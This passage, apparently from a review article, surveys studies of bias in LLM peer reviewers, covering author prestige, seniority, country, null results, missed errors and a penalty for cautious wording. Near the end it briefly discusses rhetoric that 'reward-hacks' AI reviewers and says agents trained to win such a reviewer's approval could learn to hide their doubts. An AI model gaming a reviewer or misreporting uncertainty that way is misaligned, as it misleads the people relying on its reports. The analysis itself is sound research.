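Mistral's Ministral 8B has the widest gap between the two measures. Its hard ratings look almost neutral, but its soft ratings favour the stronger institution in more than two-thirds of comparisons. DeepSeek R1 8B has a much weaker hidden preference, with soft ratings that favour the stronger institution in 52.8% of comparisons and the weaker one in 44.5%.

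Macharla Vasu and colleagues suggest that alignment training, which teaches a model to behave acceptably, may mask these preferences without removing them. A simpler explanation is that whole-number scores hide any small shift. Comparing the same model before and after alignment training would help distinguish the two explanations.

The soft results also show only which version won, so a lead of 0.01 points counts as much as a lead of 2. A win rate of 68.6% means Ministral's preference is fairly consistent, but the preference could still be very small.

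The effect of a hidden preference depends on how an organisation uses the scores. The preference has no effect if the organisation asks for one score and treats equal scores equally. It could decide the order of papers if the organisation ranks them by soft rating, or by the average of many scores from the model, since that average also reflects the less likely scores. People often average scores to reduce noise, but this can make a small, steady bias more visible.

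Macharla Vasu and colleagues also tested whether the stronger institutions won for more papers than chance would predict. They report similar win rates for Llama 3.1 70B (90.5%) and Gemini (92.9%), but Gemini's preference affected far more papers. The confidence interval for Llama matches 19 wins out of 21 papers, so the calculation must leave out the other 231 as ties. The interval for Gemini implies that about 225 papers had a winner.

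### Prestige or country

The stronger and weaker institutions in this audit also differ in location. The stronger group is in the United States, Britain, Germany, Switzerland and China. The weaker group includes universities in Ethiopia, Nigeria, Vietnam and Zimbabwe, and the invented authors have names common in those countries. Some of the apparent prestige bias could therefore be nationality bias.

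Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026), in *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models*, tried to separate the effect of a university's prestige from the effect of its being in a rich country. They varied both factors and asked four models to score applicants for scholarships, jobs, loans and grants. On a 10-point scale, prestige added 0.19 points and a rich country added 0.13. Scores did not clearly differ between applicants from a prestigious Mexican university and those from an obscure American one.

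That experiment scored people, so its numbers may not apply to papers, but it makes it likely that both influences are present in the results of Macharla Vasu and colleagues. The University of Zurich's *LLM judgement* describes a related experiment in which Federico Germani and Giovanni Spitale collected 192,000 LLM assessments of short texts on controversial topics. The models' judgements became biased when the researchers revealed a source, such as a person of a particular nationality.

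The PNAS experiment avoids this problem by comparing universities within one state, and it still finds a small penalty. But nearly all the affiliations in these audits are universities, so they don't show how an AI reviewer would respond to an affiliation with Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which is a more common status cue in AI safety.

### When prestige changes a decision

A small change in score matters only if it changes what happens to the paper. To test how often an affiliation changed the decision, Macharla Vasu and colleagues set an acceptance threshold for each model, based on its ratings of papers with no author listed. They then added a strong or weak affiliation and counted how many papers crossed the threshold.

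DeepSeek R1 8B turned 23.0% of accepted papers into rejections when the team added a weak affiliation, and 19.0% when it added a strong one. The percentages fit 29 and 24 papers out of 126. Most of these flips happened because the team added an author line at all, whichever university it named. The net effect of prestige is the difference of five papers, or 4 percentage points.

The same subtraction works for the other three models that the team reports:

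| Model | Accepted papers that became rejections (strong / weak affiliation) | Difference | Rejected papers that became acceptances (strong / weak affiliation) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 19.0% / 23.0% | 4.0 points | 7.1% / 4.8% | 2.4 points |
| DeepSeek Qwen 32B | 17.5% / 23.8% | 6.3 points | 6.3% / 3.2% | 3.2 points |
| QwQ 32B | 3.2% / 7.9% | 4.8 points | 21.4% / 17.5% | 4.0 points |
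| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 10.3% / 17.5% | 7.1 points | 16.7% / 10.3% | 6.3 points |

All eight differences favour the stronger institutions, which is good evidence of a real preference, but they are much smaller than most raw flip rates. Adding any author tended to hurt papers with the two DeepSeek models and help them with QwQ, so anonymous papers are a poor baseline here too.

The acceptance threshold is less clear. Macharla Vasu and colleagues wanted to imitate ICLR's acceptance rate of 31.7%, and say they used the "31.7th percentile" of each model's ratings. Taken literally, that is the score with 31.7% of papers below it, so about two-thirds of papers would pass. They may instead have counted from the top, which would put the threshold at the 68.3rd percentile and accept 31.7% of papers. Because the ratings are whole numbers, many papers would also tie at the threshold, and the share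 accepted might match neither figure. A different threshold would put different papers at risk of flipping between acceptance and rejection, so the table is more useful as an illustration than as a forecast for a real conference.

Human reviews from ICLR 2026 show why the position of the threshold matters. *Who Pays for Open Review?* (Zhao, Chen et al., 2026) ranked institutions in ten tiers and examined papers that had appeared online before review began, which meant reviewers could have found out who wrote them. For each step up in the tier of a paper's best-placed author, the paper's chance of an average rating of at least 4.5 rose by about 2.5 percentage points, while its chance of reaching 2 or 7 rose by only 0.2 or 0.3 points. These figures don't measure bias, because better-known authors may also write better papers. But any small shift in ratings would produce this pattern, because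 many more papers are rated near the middle of the scale than at the ends.

### Fame, seniority and publication record

Some status cues, such as seniority, affect AI reviewers more than affiliation does. Macharla Vasu and colleagues attributed the same paper to a senior principal investigator (the head of a research group) and to an undergraduate, keeping the name and university the same. On accepted papers, GPT-4o Mini, Gemini, QwQ and Mistral Small favored the senior author in more than a quarter of comparisons. None of the models favored the undergraduate often. Smaller models such as Ministral 8B favored the senior author in 6% to 15% of comparisons, and nearly all the rest were ties.

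The team also compared an author with 100 publications at leading venues to one with none. The well-published author won between 20% and 50% of comparisons with every model, and again rarely lost. With GPT-4o Mini, the well-published author won over 40% of comparisons on accepted papers, while an author from a stronger institution won 15.3%. A paper doesn't normally list its author's publication count, but an AI reviewer that searches the web could easily find it.

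Famous names and CVs can change an AI reviewer's score even when the model reviews only an abstract. In *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*, Sajeva and Merialdo (2026) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three open models on abstracts from five fields. In two experiments, they attached an impressive or unimpressive fake CV to each of 500 abstracts. In a third, they added a famous researcher's name to each of 1,000 others. The models rated ten qualities from 1 to 5, including some that have nothing to do with the author, such as grammar and the accuracy of the title.

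Unimpressive CVs lowered scores more consistently than impressive CVs or famous names raised them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not respond significantly to an impressive CV but was among the models that responded most strongly to an unimpressive one. The smallest model, Llama 3 8B, was the least biased overall. Sajeva and Merialdo suggest that larger models may be more vulnerable because they encode more information about authors and institutions. The study covered only four models from three developers, so size is just one of many differences that could explain the pattern.

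The way Sajeva and Merialdo selected abstracts also complicates their results. Many abstracts already had top marks, which a famous name could not raise, so for the detailed analysis they looked for increases among the lowest-scoring tenth of abstracts and decreases among the highest-scoring tenth. Extreme scores tend to move towards the average when anything about the test changes. The models gave identical answers to identical prompts, but a page of irrelevant text might have moved some of these scores in the same direction as the CVs did. Testing a neutral CV would show how much. The test of famous names needs a similar control, such as an obscure name, because it compared famous names only with no name.

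In 2024, Daniel von Wedel and colleagues tested an LLM for affiliation bias in an early study of abstracts, published in the medical journal JAMA. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite it as evidence that the effect is detectable in medical peer review, though sometimes small. That is closer to the later results for university names than to the larger effects found with explicit descriptions of an author's career.

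### Where the preference may come from

LLMs learn from text in which famous universities, successful careers and praise often appear together. To test whether a model had learned these associations, Howell and colleagues asked it to invent CVs for the authors in their experiment. They generated 8,000 CVs, five for each combination of name, university and field.

The model gave authors at the low-prestige universities about 63% fewer publications and 74% fewer citations, according to the regression coefficients. It was also far less likely to give them tenure, a permanent academic post, although tenure is actually more common at less research-intensive institutions. The model therefore associated prestigious universities with every other sign of success, rather than just reproducing the facts about academic careers.

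These CVs make it plausible that associations from the training data affect reviews, but they don't prove it, because GPT-4.1-nano wrote the CVs and GPT-4o-mini wrote the reviews. The CVs also gave tenure to 54.6% of men but only 31.1% of women, yet an author's gender barely changed the review scores. Evidently, a model can strongly associate a group with a certain kind of career without scoring that group's papers differently.

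Howell and colleagues think developers may have trained models to avoid bias by gender and race but not by institution. The experiment by Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache fits this idea, since an applicant's university affected the scores while the ethnic origin of the name had no detectable effect. Neither team examined how the models were trained, so this explanation remains a reasonable guess.

In *Unequal Scientific Recognition in the Age of LLMs*, Liu, Elekes and colleagues tested several models on a dataset of 100,000 physicists and found large disparities in which ones the models recognised. A famous name can act as a status cue only if the model knows it, whereas a line saying that the author has 100 top publications works even if the model doesn't recognise the author.

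Another possibility is that a model treats an affiliation as a sign of the author's resources. One of Gemini's reviews listed the University of Lagos as a minor concern because it "raises a flag for potential resource constraints". Another model's review contained the sentence "The authors are from CMU, so that's a good sign." Howell and colleagues tentatively propose a similar explanation for biology, where research often depends on expensive laboratories. However, their most reliable penalty, in the editor's scores, was largest in the social sciences.

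Models occasionally favor an author for being from a lesser-known institution. Macharla Vasu and colleagues found a few reviews that gave such an author the benefit of the doubt, for example by suggesting that this might be the author's first submission, and raised the score slightly. A model's stated reasons may not be what determined its score, so a review that never mentions the author could still be biased.

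### Newer models

Most of the models in these audits date from 2024 or early 2025. Howell and colleagues finished collecting responses in February 2025, and GPT-4o-mini was already a small, cheap model then. Someone choosing an AI reviewer now would probably use a far more capable model.

The best evidence on later models is an audit that Zhao and colleagues published in September 2026. They gave 600 ICLR 2026 submissions to two OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and three Anthropic models (Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5). Each model rated every paper four times, once with no author and once each with a low-, middle- and high-reputation author. The prompt described the low-reputation author as "a less established researcher with limited prior publications" and the high-reputation one as well known, with over 100,000 citations.

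Changing the author from low-reputation to high-reputation raised the average rating by between 0.2 and 0.6 points in four of the five models. For Claude Opus 5, the increase was 0.5 points. If the models used the ICLR reviewers' scale, which runs from 0 to 10 in steps of two, a 0.5-point increase would be equivalent to one paper in four moving up a step. In *When AI reviews science*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 on average added 0.25 points for a world-leading laboratory and took off 0.72 for a lesser-known institution.

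So greater capability has not removed the bias. It is harder to tell whether newer models are more or less biased than older ones, because the cues are so different. A mention of 100,000 citations in the prompt is much harder to ignore than the word "Harvard" under a title, and it may lead the model to treat reputation as a review criterion.

The same problem affects comparisons with people. Zhao and colleagues also compared human ratings of papers whose authors could be identified online with ratings of papers whose authors could not. Ratings rose more with an institution's prestige when the authors could be identified. The estimated extra rise was 0.06 to 0.19 points across the whole range of institutions, and it was statistically significant for two of the three measures of a team's prestige. That is smaller than the effect in most of the AI models. But many of the human reviewers may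 never have looked up the authors, and those who did saw an ordinary list of names, whereas the AI models were told the author's reputation explicitly.

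## Why some studies find no prestige effect

Two studies published in 2026 varied authors' affiliations and found no prestige bias. A third found that large commercial models favour researchers from poorer countries when allocating scarce academic resources. Much of the disagreement with audits that did find prestige bias comes from how researchers measured a small effect, but some of it remains unexplained.

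### Two null results

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) tested two models that anyone can download, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Mistral's Pixtral-Large, on 165 submissions to ICLR 2026. The submissions ranged from papers that human reviewers clearly liked to papers they clearly disliked. Each model scored every paper from 1 to 10 with no author named, with an author at a highly ranked institution, and with an author at an obscure-sounding one. It scored each of these versions three times with the paper's figures and three times without them, so every average below covers 990 reviews.

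| Model | No author | High-prestige | Low-prestige |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7.43 | 7.44 | 7.38 |
| Pixtral-Large | 7.11 | 7.13 | 7.08 |

Alharbi also planted 145 errors in 55 of the papers. One changed a speed-up from 2.25 times to 2.5 times in one place but left the correct number in the results. Another made the authors appear to train and test their model on the same data. Nearly all the errors contradicted something else in the text, and the rest contradicted a figure, so a careful reader could have caught them.

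The models caught about as many errors regardless of the author's affiliation. Compared with anonymous papers, the odds of catching an error were 1.09 times as high with a prestigious affiliation and 1.04 times as high with an obscure one. Neither difference is statistically significant. The p-value for the prestigious affiliation, 0.19, implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.96 to 1.24, so a prestigious affiliation is unlikely to have reduced the odds by more than about 4%. This is good evidence that prestige did not make these models miss more errors, especially since changing the prompt doubled the odds on the same test.

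Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Peer Review in Transplantation Research*, gave five open models 200 published papers and asked which quarter of the journal rankings each paper belonged in. They attributed every paper to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), to the Walter Reed Army Institute, which came last in the ranking they used, or to no institution. No model's answers changed significantly, although the changes for Qwen 2.5 (p = 0.054) and Gemma 2 (p = 0.08) were close to significance.

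However, the models judged the papers poorly. The best run put 35% of papers in the right quarter, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Up to 84% of answers were in the right quarter or one next to it, but putting every paper in the second quarter would have scored 75%. Shen and colleagues warn that the apparent objectivity is "conditional and brittle".

### Small effects that look like no effect

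Both of Alharbi's models scored papers slightly higher with a prestigious affiliation than with an obscure one, by 0.06 and 0.05 points, or about 0.8% and 0.7% of the score. Alharbi concluded that this was not bias, but Howell and colleagues found penalties of similar size in the PNAS experiment, 1.0% and 0.6%, and called them bias.

Howell and colleagues collected about 80,000 responses to each question, enough to tell an effect this small from zero. Alharbi's statistical analysis covers error detection and gives no margin of error for the differences in score, so the match could be a coincidence. The match also doesn't extend to anonymous papers. In the PNAS experiment, naming a man with a typically white American name at Harvard or Stanford raised the editor's score by about 1.3% compared with naming nobody. In Alharbi's experiment, a prestigious affiliation raised scores by 0.1% to 0.3%.

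Shen and colleagues' counts also lean towards prestige. The table shows how many of the 200 papers each model placed in the top half of journals.

| Model | NIH | Walter Reed | No affiliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 187 | 185 | 185 |
| Mistral 7B | 167 | 163 | 155 |
| DeepSeek R1 14B | 84 | 82 | 76 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71 | 61 | 57 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27 | 24 | 24 |

All five models placed more papers in the top half when the author was at the NIH than at Walter Reed, by an average of 2.1 percentage points. Shen and colleagues cite a similar gap of 1.7 points from Daniel von Wedel's earlier test of GPT-3.5. They also report that Qwen put significantly more NIH papers in the bottom quarter, which would be evidence against prestige bias, but that result rests on two papers.

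The study's statistical test was not well suited to finding a small effect because it treated the three versions of each paper as different papers. Qwen, for example, placed ten more papers in the top half under the NIH's name, but the published totals don't show how many papers moved up and how many moved down. If ten moved up and none moved down, chance would produce a difference that large only about 0.2% of the time, compared with about 20% if 30 moved up and 20 moved down.

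The cue was also mild, because Walter Reed is a well-known medical research centre. The task gave the models a legitimate reason to use the affiliation, since researchers at leading institutions publish more often in leading journals. A model that ignored it may simply have been bad at predicting journals.

Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache ran two experiments on the same model that show how easily a small effect can be mistaken for no effect. When they varied a university's prestige and country, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave applicants from prestigious universities 0.24 points more, with a confidence interval of 0.11 to 0.38. In the other experiment, they compared MIT with the University of Guayaquil in Ecuador and also varied the journal in which the applicant had published. Haiku gave MIT applicants 0.23 points more, but the interval ran from −0.13 to 0.59. The two estimates are almost identical,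 but the second counts as a null result because its interval includes zero.

The second estimate was probably less precise because the journal name changed scores so much. Across the four models tested, naming *Nature* instead of an obscure journal that Leyva-Vázquez edits raised scores by 1.94 points, nearly six times the effect of the institution. An audit that varies only universities can therefore miss a much stronger status cue.

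### Scores that hardly move

If a model gives almost every paper the same score, prestige can make little difference to the scores. In Alharbi's study, human reviewers gave an average of 3.4 to the clear rejections and 6.8 to the clear acceptances. When the two models read only the text, their average score for every group of papers was between 7.0 and 7.2. When they also saw the figures, the averages ranged from 7.1 to 8.1.

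These scores were not at the top of the scale, so a famous name could still have raised them, but the quality of the paper hardly affected them either. Qwen's 0.06-point difference between prestigious and obscure affiliations is nearly a third of the 0.2-point spread between groups of papers. In the economics experiment by Pataranutaporn and colleagues, the effect of a famous name was only about a tenth of the effect of a leading journal compared with a low-ranked one. Alharbi's numbers are too coarse to show that these models were more biased relative to how much they responded to quality, but they don't show that the models were less biased.

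Alharbi's settings could also have hidden a small preference. Both models ran at a temperature of 0.3, which makes a model's most likely answers even more likely. This setting raises each probability to the power of 1/0.3, or about 3.3, and rescales the results to add up to one. In the earlier example, a model gives a 7 instead of a 6 with a probability of 10% for an author in Lagos and 15% for one at MIT. At a temperature of 0.3, those probabilities become about 0.07% and 0.3%. The difference in the average score shrinks from 0.05 points to about 0.002, and repeating the review would not recover it.

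Macharla Vasu and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating soft ratings. Someone could do the same with Alharbi's two models, since both are available to download. Until someone does, nobody can say whether the models had no preference or had one that their scores did not show.

Older models often compress scores into a narrow range. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026), GPT-4o gave almost all the conference papers it reviewed a 6 or a 7, including papers that people had rated poorly. Whether a model scores papers too high or too low varies by developer. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) reports that Gemini, Qwen and Llama models overrate papers, by as much as 2.4 points, while GPT-5.4 underrates them.

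Newer models are better at separating accepted papers from rejected ones. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) tested three of them on 300 ICLR 2026 submissions. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave accepted papers a median score of 6 and rejected papers a median of 4, the same as human reviewers. Gemini 3.1 Pro's medians were 8 and 6. Human reviewers rated papers chosen for talks above those chosen for posters, but none of the three models did.

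Alharbi's null result may therefore not apply to current models. Zhao and colleagues found larger effects of reputation in most of the newer models they audited, which fits the idea that a model whose scores respond to quality will also respond to status. But Zhao and colleagues also used a more explicit cue, which could explain the difference just as well.

### When a model must choose between people

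AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) found in *Need or Reputation?* that the way a tester asks for a decision can completely hide a model's preference. They had five models play a professor who receives emails asking for a paywalled article, an unpublished dataset or the professor's CV. In a pilot study, each model received one request at a time and approved every request, regardless of where the sender lived.

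The team then made the models choose between a person from the Global North (mostly rich countries) and one from the Global South (mostly poorer countries). Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the person from the Global South 87% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 81% and GPT-4o 75%. Two small open models chose that person less than half the time, Llama 3.1 8B in 30% of cases and Gemma 3n in 15%. The large and small models differ in size, safety training and training data, so the experiment cannot show which of these matters.

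The large models' choices mostly followed national income. When two people came from equally rich countries, the estimated chance of choosing the one from the Global South was 60% for Gemini, 48% for Claude and 35% for GPT-4o. The small models favoured the Global North, and income made little difference to their choices.

This does not contradict the audits of paper review, because the models were deciding who should get help. Coming from a poor country may suggest greater need in that task and weaker research in another. In the experiment by Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache, for example, applicants from rich countries scored slightly higher. Similarly, when sharing data, GPT-4o and Gemini almost always chose a PhD candidate over a tenured professor, yet models tend to score a paper higher when its author is senior.

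Forcing a choice may also exaggerate a preference. The two people differed only in their country, so a model could base its choice only on that or on the order of the options. Claude refused to choose in 3.3% of cases, usually on the grounds that choosing by nationality alone would be discrimination. The experiment shows how the models break a tie, which matters if an organisation asks an AI reviewer to rank equally good proposals. It is weaker evidence of how they would treat each proposal separately.

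The factorial experiment by Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache leaves open whether prestige or country matters more when models score people. They compared MIT, the National Autonomous University of Mexico (UNAM), Framingham State University in the United States and the University of Guayaquil. Each effect is the average score of two universities minus the average of the other two:

Prestige effect = (MIT + UNAM − Framingham − Guayaquil) / 2

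Country effect = (MIT + Framingham − UNAM − Guayaquil) / 2

Subtracting the country effect from the prestige effect leaves UNAM − Framingham, which was 0.06 points with an interval of −0.07 to 0.19. The experiment is good evidence that both effects exist, but much weaker evidence that prestige "exceeds" country by a factor of 1.5, because that interval includes zero.

### Poor scrutiny as the larger fault

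Alharbi attributes the results to "limitations in LLM performance rather than model bias". With an ordinary prompt, the two models caught 12.1% of the planted errors. Telling them to check the abstract against the results and the figures against the text raised this to only 22.2%.

The models missed different errors. Pixtral caught about 70% of the invalid statistical claims, such as a "significant" improvement with a p-value of 0.08, while Qwen caught 28% of them from the text alone and 17% with figures. Qwen caught almost none of the contradictory numbers. Neither model caught any reversed trends, such as a claim that accuracy fell as a network got deeper when the tables showed it rising. Providing the figures reduced detection and raised scores. Half of the reviews written without the figures described them anyway.

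Alharbi also used Qwen as an editor that read the paper and its reviews and decided whether to accept it. Its decisions matched the conference's 60.6% of the time, exactly as often as a rule that accepted any paper with an average score of at least 6. Every group's average score was above 7, so changing the affiliation had almost no chance of changing that rule's decision.

The study has no human baseline for the planted errors. People can also be poor at finding errors. In the orthopaedics trial by Okike and colleagues, reviewers caught fewer than one of five on average. Pixtral also both proposed the errors and judged whether each review had found them, although Alharbi rechecked 63 of its judgements and agreed with 92%. Even so, missing most of the checkable errors is a far bigger problem for anyone considering these two models than a 0.06-point difference in score.

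The models may also have seemed indifferent to status because they scrutinised the papers poorly. Prestige can influence a reviewer who has a doubt to resolve. A person who notices a missing control experiment might assume that a famous laboratory ran it and an unknown one did not. A model that never notices the gap may write the same review for both. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark of AI reviewers, found that their reviews looked much the same for accepted and rejected papers. *PRISM* suggests that this consistency may protect AI reviewers from the halo effect, in which one good impression influences other judgements, but also limits their ability to find fatal flaws.

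However, a reviewer that doesn't check the content might rely on the author's reputation instead. A simple model shows how both could happen:

Score = a + b × [w × evidence + (1 − w) × reputation]

Here "evidence" is what the reviewer finds in the paper, "reputation" is the quality it expects from the author, and w is the weight it gives to the evidence. The reviewer's usual score is a, and b is how much its opinion changes the score. Careless reading lowers w, which gives reputation more weight. But if b is close to zero, the reviewer gives every paper nearly the same score, whatever w is. The scores from Alharbi's models are consistent with a low b, since even clearly bad papers received about 7. Improving such a model might raise b without raising w, and a hidden preference for famous authors would then affect the scores.

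### Explanations the data can and cannot separate

Alharbi acknowledges that the invented institutions tested unfamiliarity and modest-sounding names. A model cannot have learned negative associations with a university that doesn't exist, whereas Howell et al. and Macharla Vasu et al. used real ones. This could explain why Alharbi found almost no penalty for obscure authors, but not why prestigious authors got almost no bonus, since their institutions were real and still added only 0.01 to 0.02 points compared with no author.

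Testing papers far from the acceptance threshold can explain why few decisions change, but not why average scores stay the same. Alharbi's sample also included 50 borderline papers and 50 clear rejections. Shen and colleagues used only published papers. This may have weakened the effect, because Macharla Vasu and colleagues found a somewhat stronger preference on rejected papers in most of their models.

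The developer alone does not explain the null result well either. Alharbi's two models came from Mistral and Alibaba, and Macharla Vasu and colleagues found a preference for stronger institutions in different versions of models from the same companies. Their prompt also told the models to be "extremely selective and critical", which may have made the scores more responsive. The studies also used different papers, affiliations and temperatures, so the published results cannot separate the effect of the model from the effects of these choices. Running Alharbi's papers again with real low-ranked universities, and recording the probability of every score, would show how much of the null result comes from the test itself.

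## The effect of confident writing on AI reviewers

An anonymized paper still has its author's tone. In an experiment from October 2026, all six AI reviewers tended to score confidently worded papers higher than cautiously worded versions of the same papers. Most of the difference seems to come from reviewers penalizing caution, though part of that penalty may be a fair response to a weaker claim.

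Linguists call words such as "may", "suggests" and "likely" hedges, because they weaken a writer's commitment to a claim. Boosters, such as "clearly" and "demonstrates", strengthen it. Suppose a team tests a probe, a tool for finding signs of lying inside a language model. With the same data, the team could write "These results demonstrate that the probe detects deception in all three models" or "These results suggest that the probe may detect deception in all three models".

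### Rewriting 504 papers

In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite each of 504 anonymised ICLR 2026 submissions, half accepted and half rejected, in four ways: more confidently, more cautiously, in English typical of a native speaker, and in English typical of a fluent non-native speaker. They told Claude to keep every result, number, citation and technical term, and not to change the scope of any claim. Six models then reviewed each version separately and rated it from 1 to 10. Several members of the team had also worked on the audit that gave ICLR 2025 papers invented authors.

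The team compared the rewrites with the originals using two measures of similarity, and both came out close to their maximum. These measures are blunt, since a paper with dozens of extra hedges still covers the same subject in the same vocabulary. A count of hedges and boosters confirmed that the tone had changed as intended:

| Version | Hedges per 1,000 words | Boosters per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|
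| Original | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Confident | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Cautious | 13.6 | 0.7 |

All six reviewers preferred the confident version. The next table shows how often each version scored higher and how often a reviewer would have accepted only one of them. The acceptance threshold was 4.5, so a rating of 5 was enough.

| Reviewer | Higher score (confident / cautious / tie) | Ratio | Accepted in one version only (confident / cautious) |
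|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% / 8% / 72% | 2.7 | 5.6% / 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% / 6% / 54% | 7.0 | 21.0% / 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% / 27% / 37% | 1.3 | 15.1% / 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% / 9% / 39% | 6.0 | 0.2% / 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 36% / 10% / 55% | 3.7 | 0.2% / 0.0% |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% / 19% / 26% | 2.9 | 19.6% / 7.9% |

With Sonnet as the reviewer, the confident tone gained acceptance for about 106 of 504 papers (21.0%) and lost it for about 14 (2.8%), a net gain of about 92 papers, or 18 percentage points. The net gain was 11.7 points with GLM and about 5 with GPT-5.5 and Gemini. Gemini's decisions flipped often in both directions because its scores are noisy. When it reviewed the same paper repeatedly, its ratings had a standard deviation of 1.24 points, compared with about 0.5 for Sonnet and GPT-5.5.

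Gemma preferred confident writing almost as strongly as Sonnet did, but this rarely changed its decisions because it gave nearly every paper about a 7. Sonnet's average scores fell on either side of the decision threshold, at 4.6 for the confident versions and 4.2 for the cautious ones.

Of the three commercial models, Sonnet also gave scores closest to those of human reviewers. An AI reviewer's scores can therefore be close to human scores on average and still depend strongly on tone.

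Confident wording raised the scores for soundness, significance and evidence in all six models. Native-sounding English made little difference. Its ratios ranged from 0.9 to 1.3, and none of the six was statistically significant. Four models rated the native-sounding versions as slightly clearer, but not better overall. When the team combined the two changes, Sonnet scored confident non-native papers above cautious native ones 24% of the time and below them 4% of the time.

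The null result for native English could mean that the rewrites were too subtle. To check, Macharla Vasu and colleagues told the reviewers to give substantial weight to linguistic style. GPT-5.5 then preferred the native-sounding version by a ratio of 6.8 and Sonnet by 4.3, so those models could evidently tell the difference. Qwen and GLM still showed no significant preference, which makes their null results less informative. The non-native versions had no grammatical mistakes, so the experiment did not test papers in broken English.

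### A penalty for caution or a reward for boldness

The cautious rewrite changed the papers much more than the confident rewrite did. In a 6,000-word paper, the cautious version would have about 82 hedges, compared with nine in the original. The confident version would have about four fewer hedges than the original and eight more boosters. Comparing the two rewrites therefore mostly measures the effect of heavy hedging.

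Scores for the unmodified papers help to show which change mattered:

| Reviewer | Original | Confident | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.55 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.68 | 4.58 | 4.17 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.29 | 4.74 | 4.52 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 7.12 | 7.24 | 6.73 |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 8.02 | 8.02 | 7.71 |
| GLM 4.7 | 6.28 | 6.12 | 5.34 |

All six reviewers scored the cautious versions significantly below the originals. Only two, GPT-5.5 and Gemma, scored the confident versions significantly above the originals, by about a tenth of a point. Sonnet and Gemini scored the confident versions below the originals.

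Something besides tone affected Gemini's scores. It scored the confident rewrite 0.55 points below the original, and the cautious rewrite only 0.22 points below the confident one. One possible reason is that Claude had instructions to delete every mention of an appendix, since the reviewers would not see one. If the originals kept those mentions, a reviewer might have given them credit for proofs or experiments it assumed were in the appendix. The gap between the two rewrites is therefore a safer estimate of the effect of tone than the gap between either rewrite and the original.

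The team also tried to separate the effects of hedges and boosters, using a program that added or removed only these words. Removing boosters from the confident versions significantly changed only Sonnet's scores. Adding hedges to the confident versions, up to 7.0 per 1,000 words, lowered the scores given by all three models tested. Sonnet preferred the text without the extra hedges for 39% of papers and the text with them for 6%. The split was almost the same in the main experiment, where the cautious versions had nearly twice as many hedges.

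However, adding boosters to the cautious versions also lowered the scores that all three models gave. Words that a program inserts by rule can read awkwardly, and it is confusing to say that a result "clearly may" hold, so some of the loss in both tests could come from clumsy prose. GPT-5.5 penalised about two extra boosters per 1,000 words nearly as often as it penalised six extra hedges, and Gemini did much the same. Only Sonnet penalised hedges far more than boosters. Adding neutral words in the same way would show how much of the effect comes from the hedges themselves.

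### When a hedge changes the claim

A critic could object that the cautious papers deserved lower scores because their claims were weaker. A reader who has only the text might reasonably value "the probe may detect deception" less than "the probe detects deception".

Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested for changes in meaning with AlignScore, a program that estimates how well one text supports the statements in another. The confident versions scored 0.965 out of 1 and the cautious versions 0.895. When the team removed the hedges and boosters before scoring, the cautious score rose to 0.935 and the confident score stayed the same. The hedges and boosters thus account for a little over half of the gap, and other edits for the rest.

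In one of the paper's own examples, the introduction describes a method for rewriting papers "while preserving" their content, and the cautious version changes this to "while seeking to preserve" it. The second phrase gives readers reason to wonder whether the attempt succeeded, so a slightly lower soundness score would not be absurd.

The tables and numbers had not changed, so a reviewer that relied on them would have had little reason to lower its score. In ordinary research, a reader can learn something from an author's hedge, for example that the result was fragile when the author tried to repeat it. The hedges Claude added carried no such information. The experiment shows that the reviewers respond to expressed doubt, but it cannot show how often they would be wrong to do so when authors choose their own words.

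The instructions to the reviewer might have encouraged the penalty, since they warned against giving vague sections the benefit of the doubt. The team therefore tested Sonnet on 126 of the papers with shorter prompts that omitted this warning. Sonnet still preferred the confident version by ratios of at least 7 to 1.

A reviewer's preference for confident writing matters more in AI safety than in fields where later experiments soon correct exaggerated claims. Suppose a team runs 200 independent tests for sabotage and observes none. The data rule out a sabotage rate above about 1.5% with 95% confidence, but they cannot show that the rate is zero. "We found no sabotage in 200 tests, so the rate is probably below 1.5%" is therefore more accurate than "The model does not sabotage its users", though the second sounds stronger. An AI reviewer that favours the second sentence would let through the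 overconfidence that Bowkis and colleagues fear in an overall safety assessment. Agents trained to win its approval could also learn to leave out their doubts.

The experiment tested only verbal hedges, though, and AI reviewers may not penalize numerical bounds in the same way. It also provides little evidence about the moderate hedging that a careful safety paper might use, because its only test at that level, with 7.0 hedges per 1,000 words, was imperfect.

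### Other rewriting experiments

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, also found that cautious writing lowers ratings more than bold writing raises them, at least for some kinds of claim. They chose 120 ICLR 2026 submissions across the full range of human ratings and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite them along six dimensions, one at a time and in both directions. Five models reviewed the rewritten papers. The table gives the average change in overall rating from the original paper.

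| What the rewrite changed | Stronger version | Weaker version |
|---|---|---|
| Claims of novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 |
| Emphasis on favourable comparisons | +0.29 | −0.30 |
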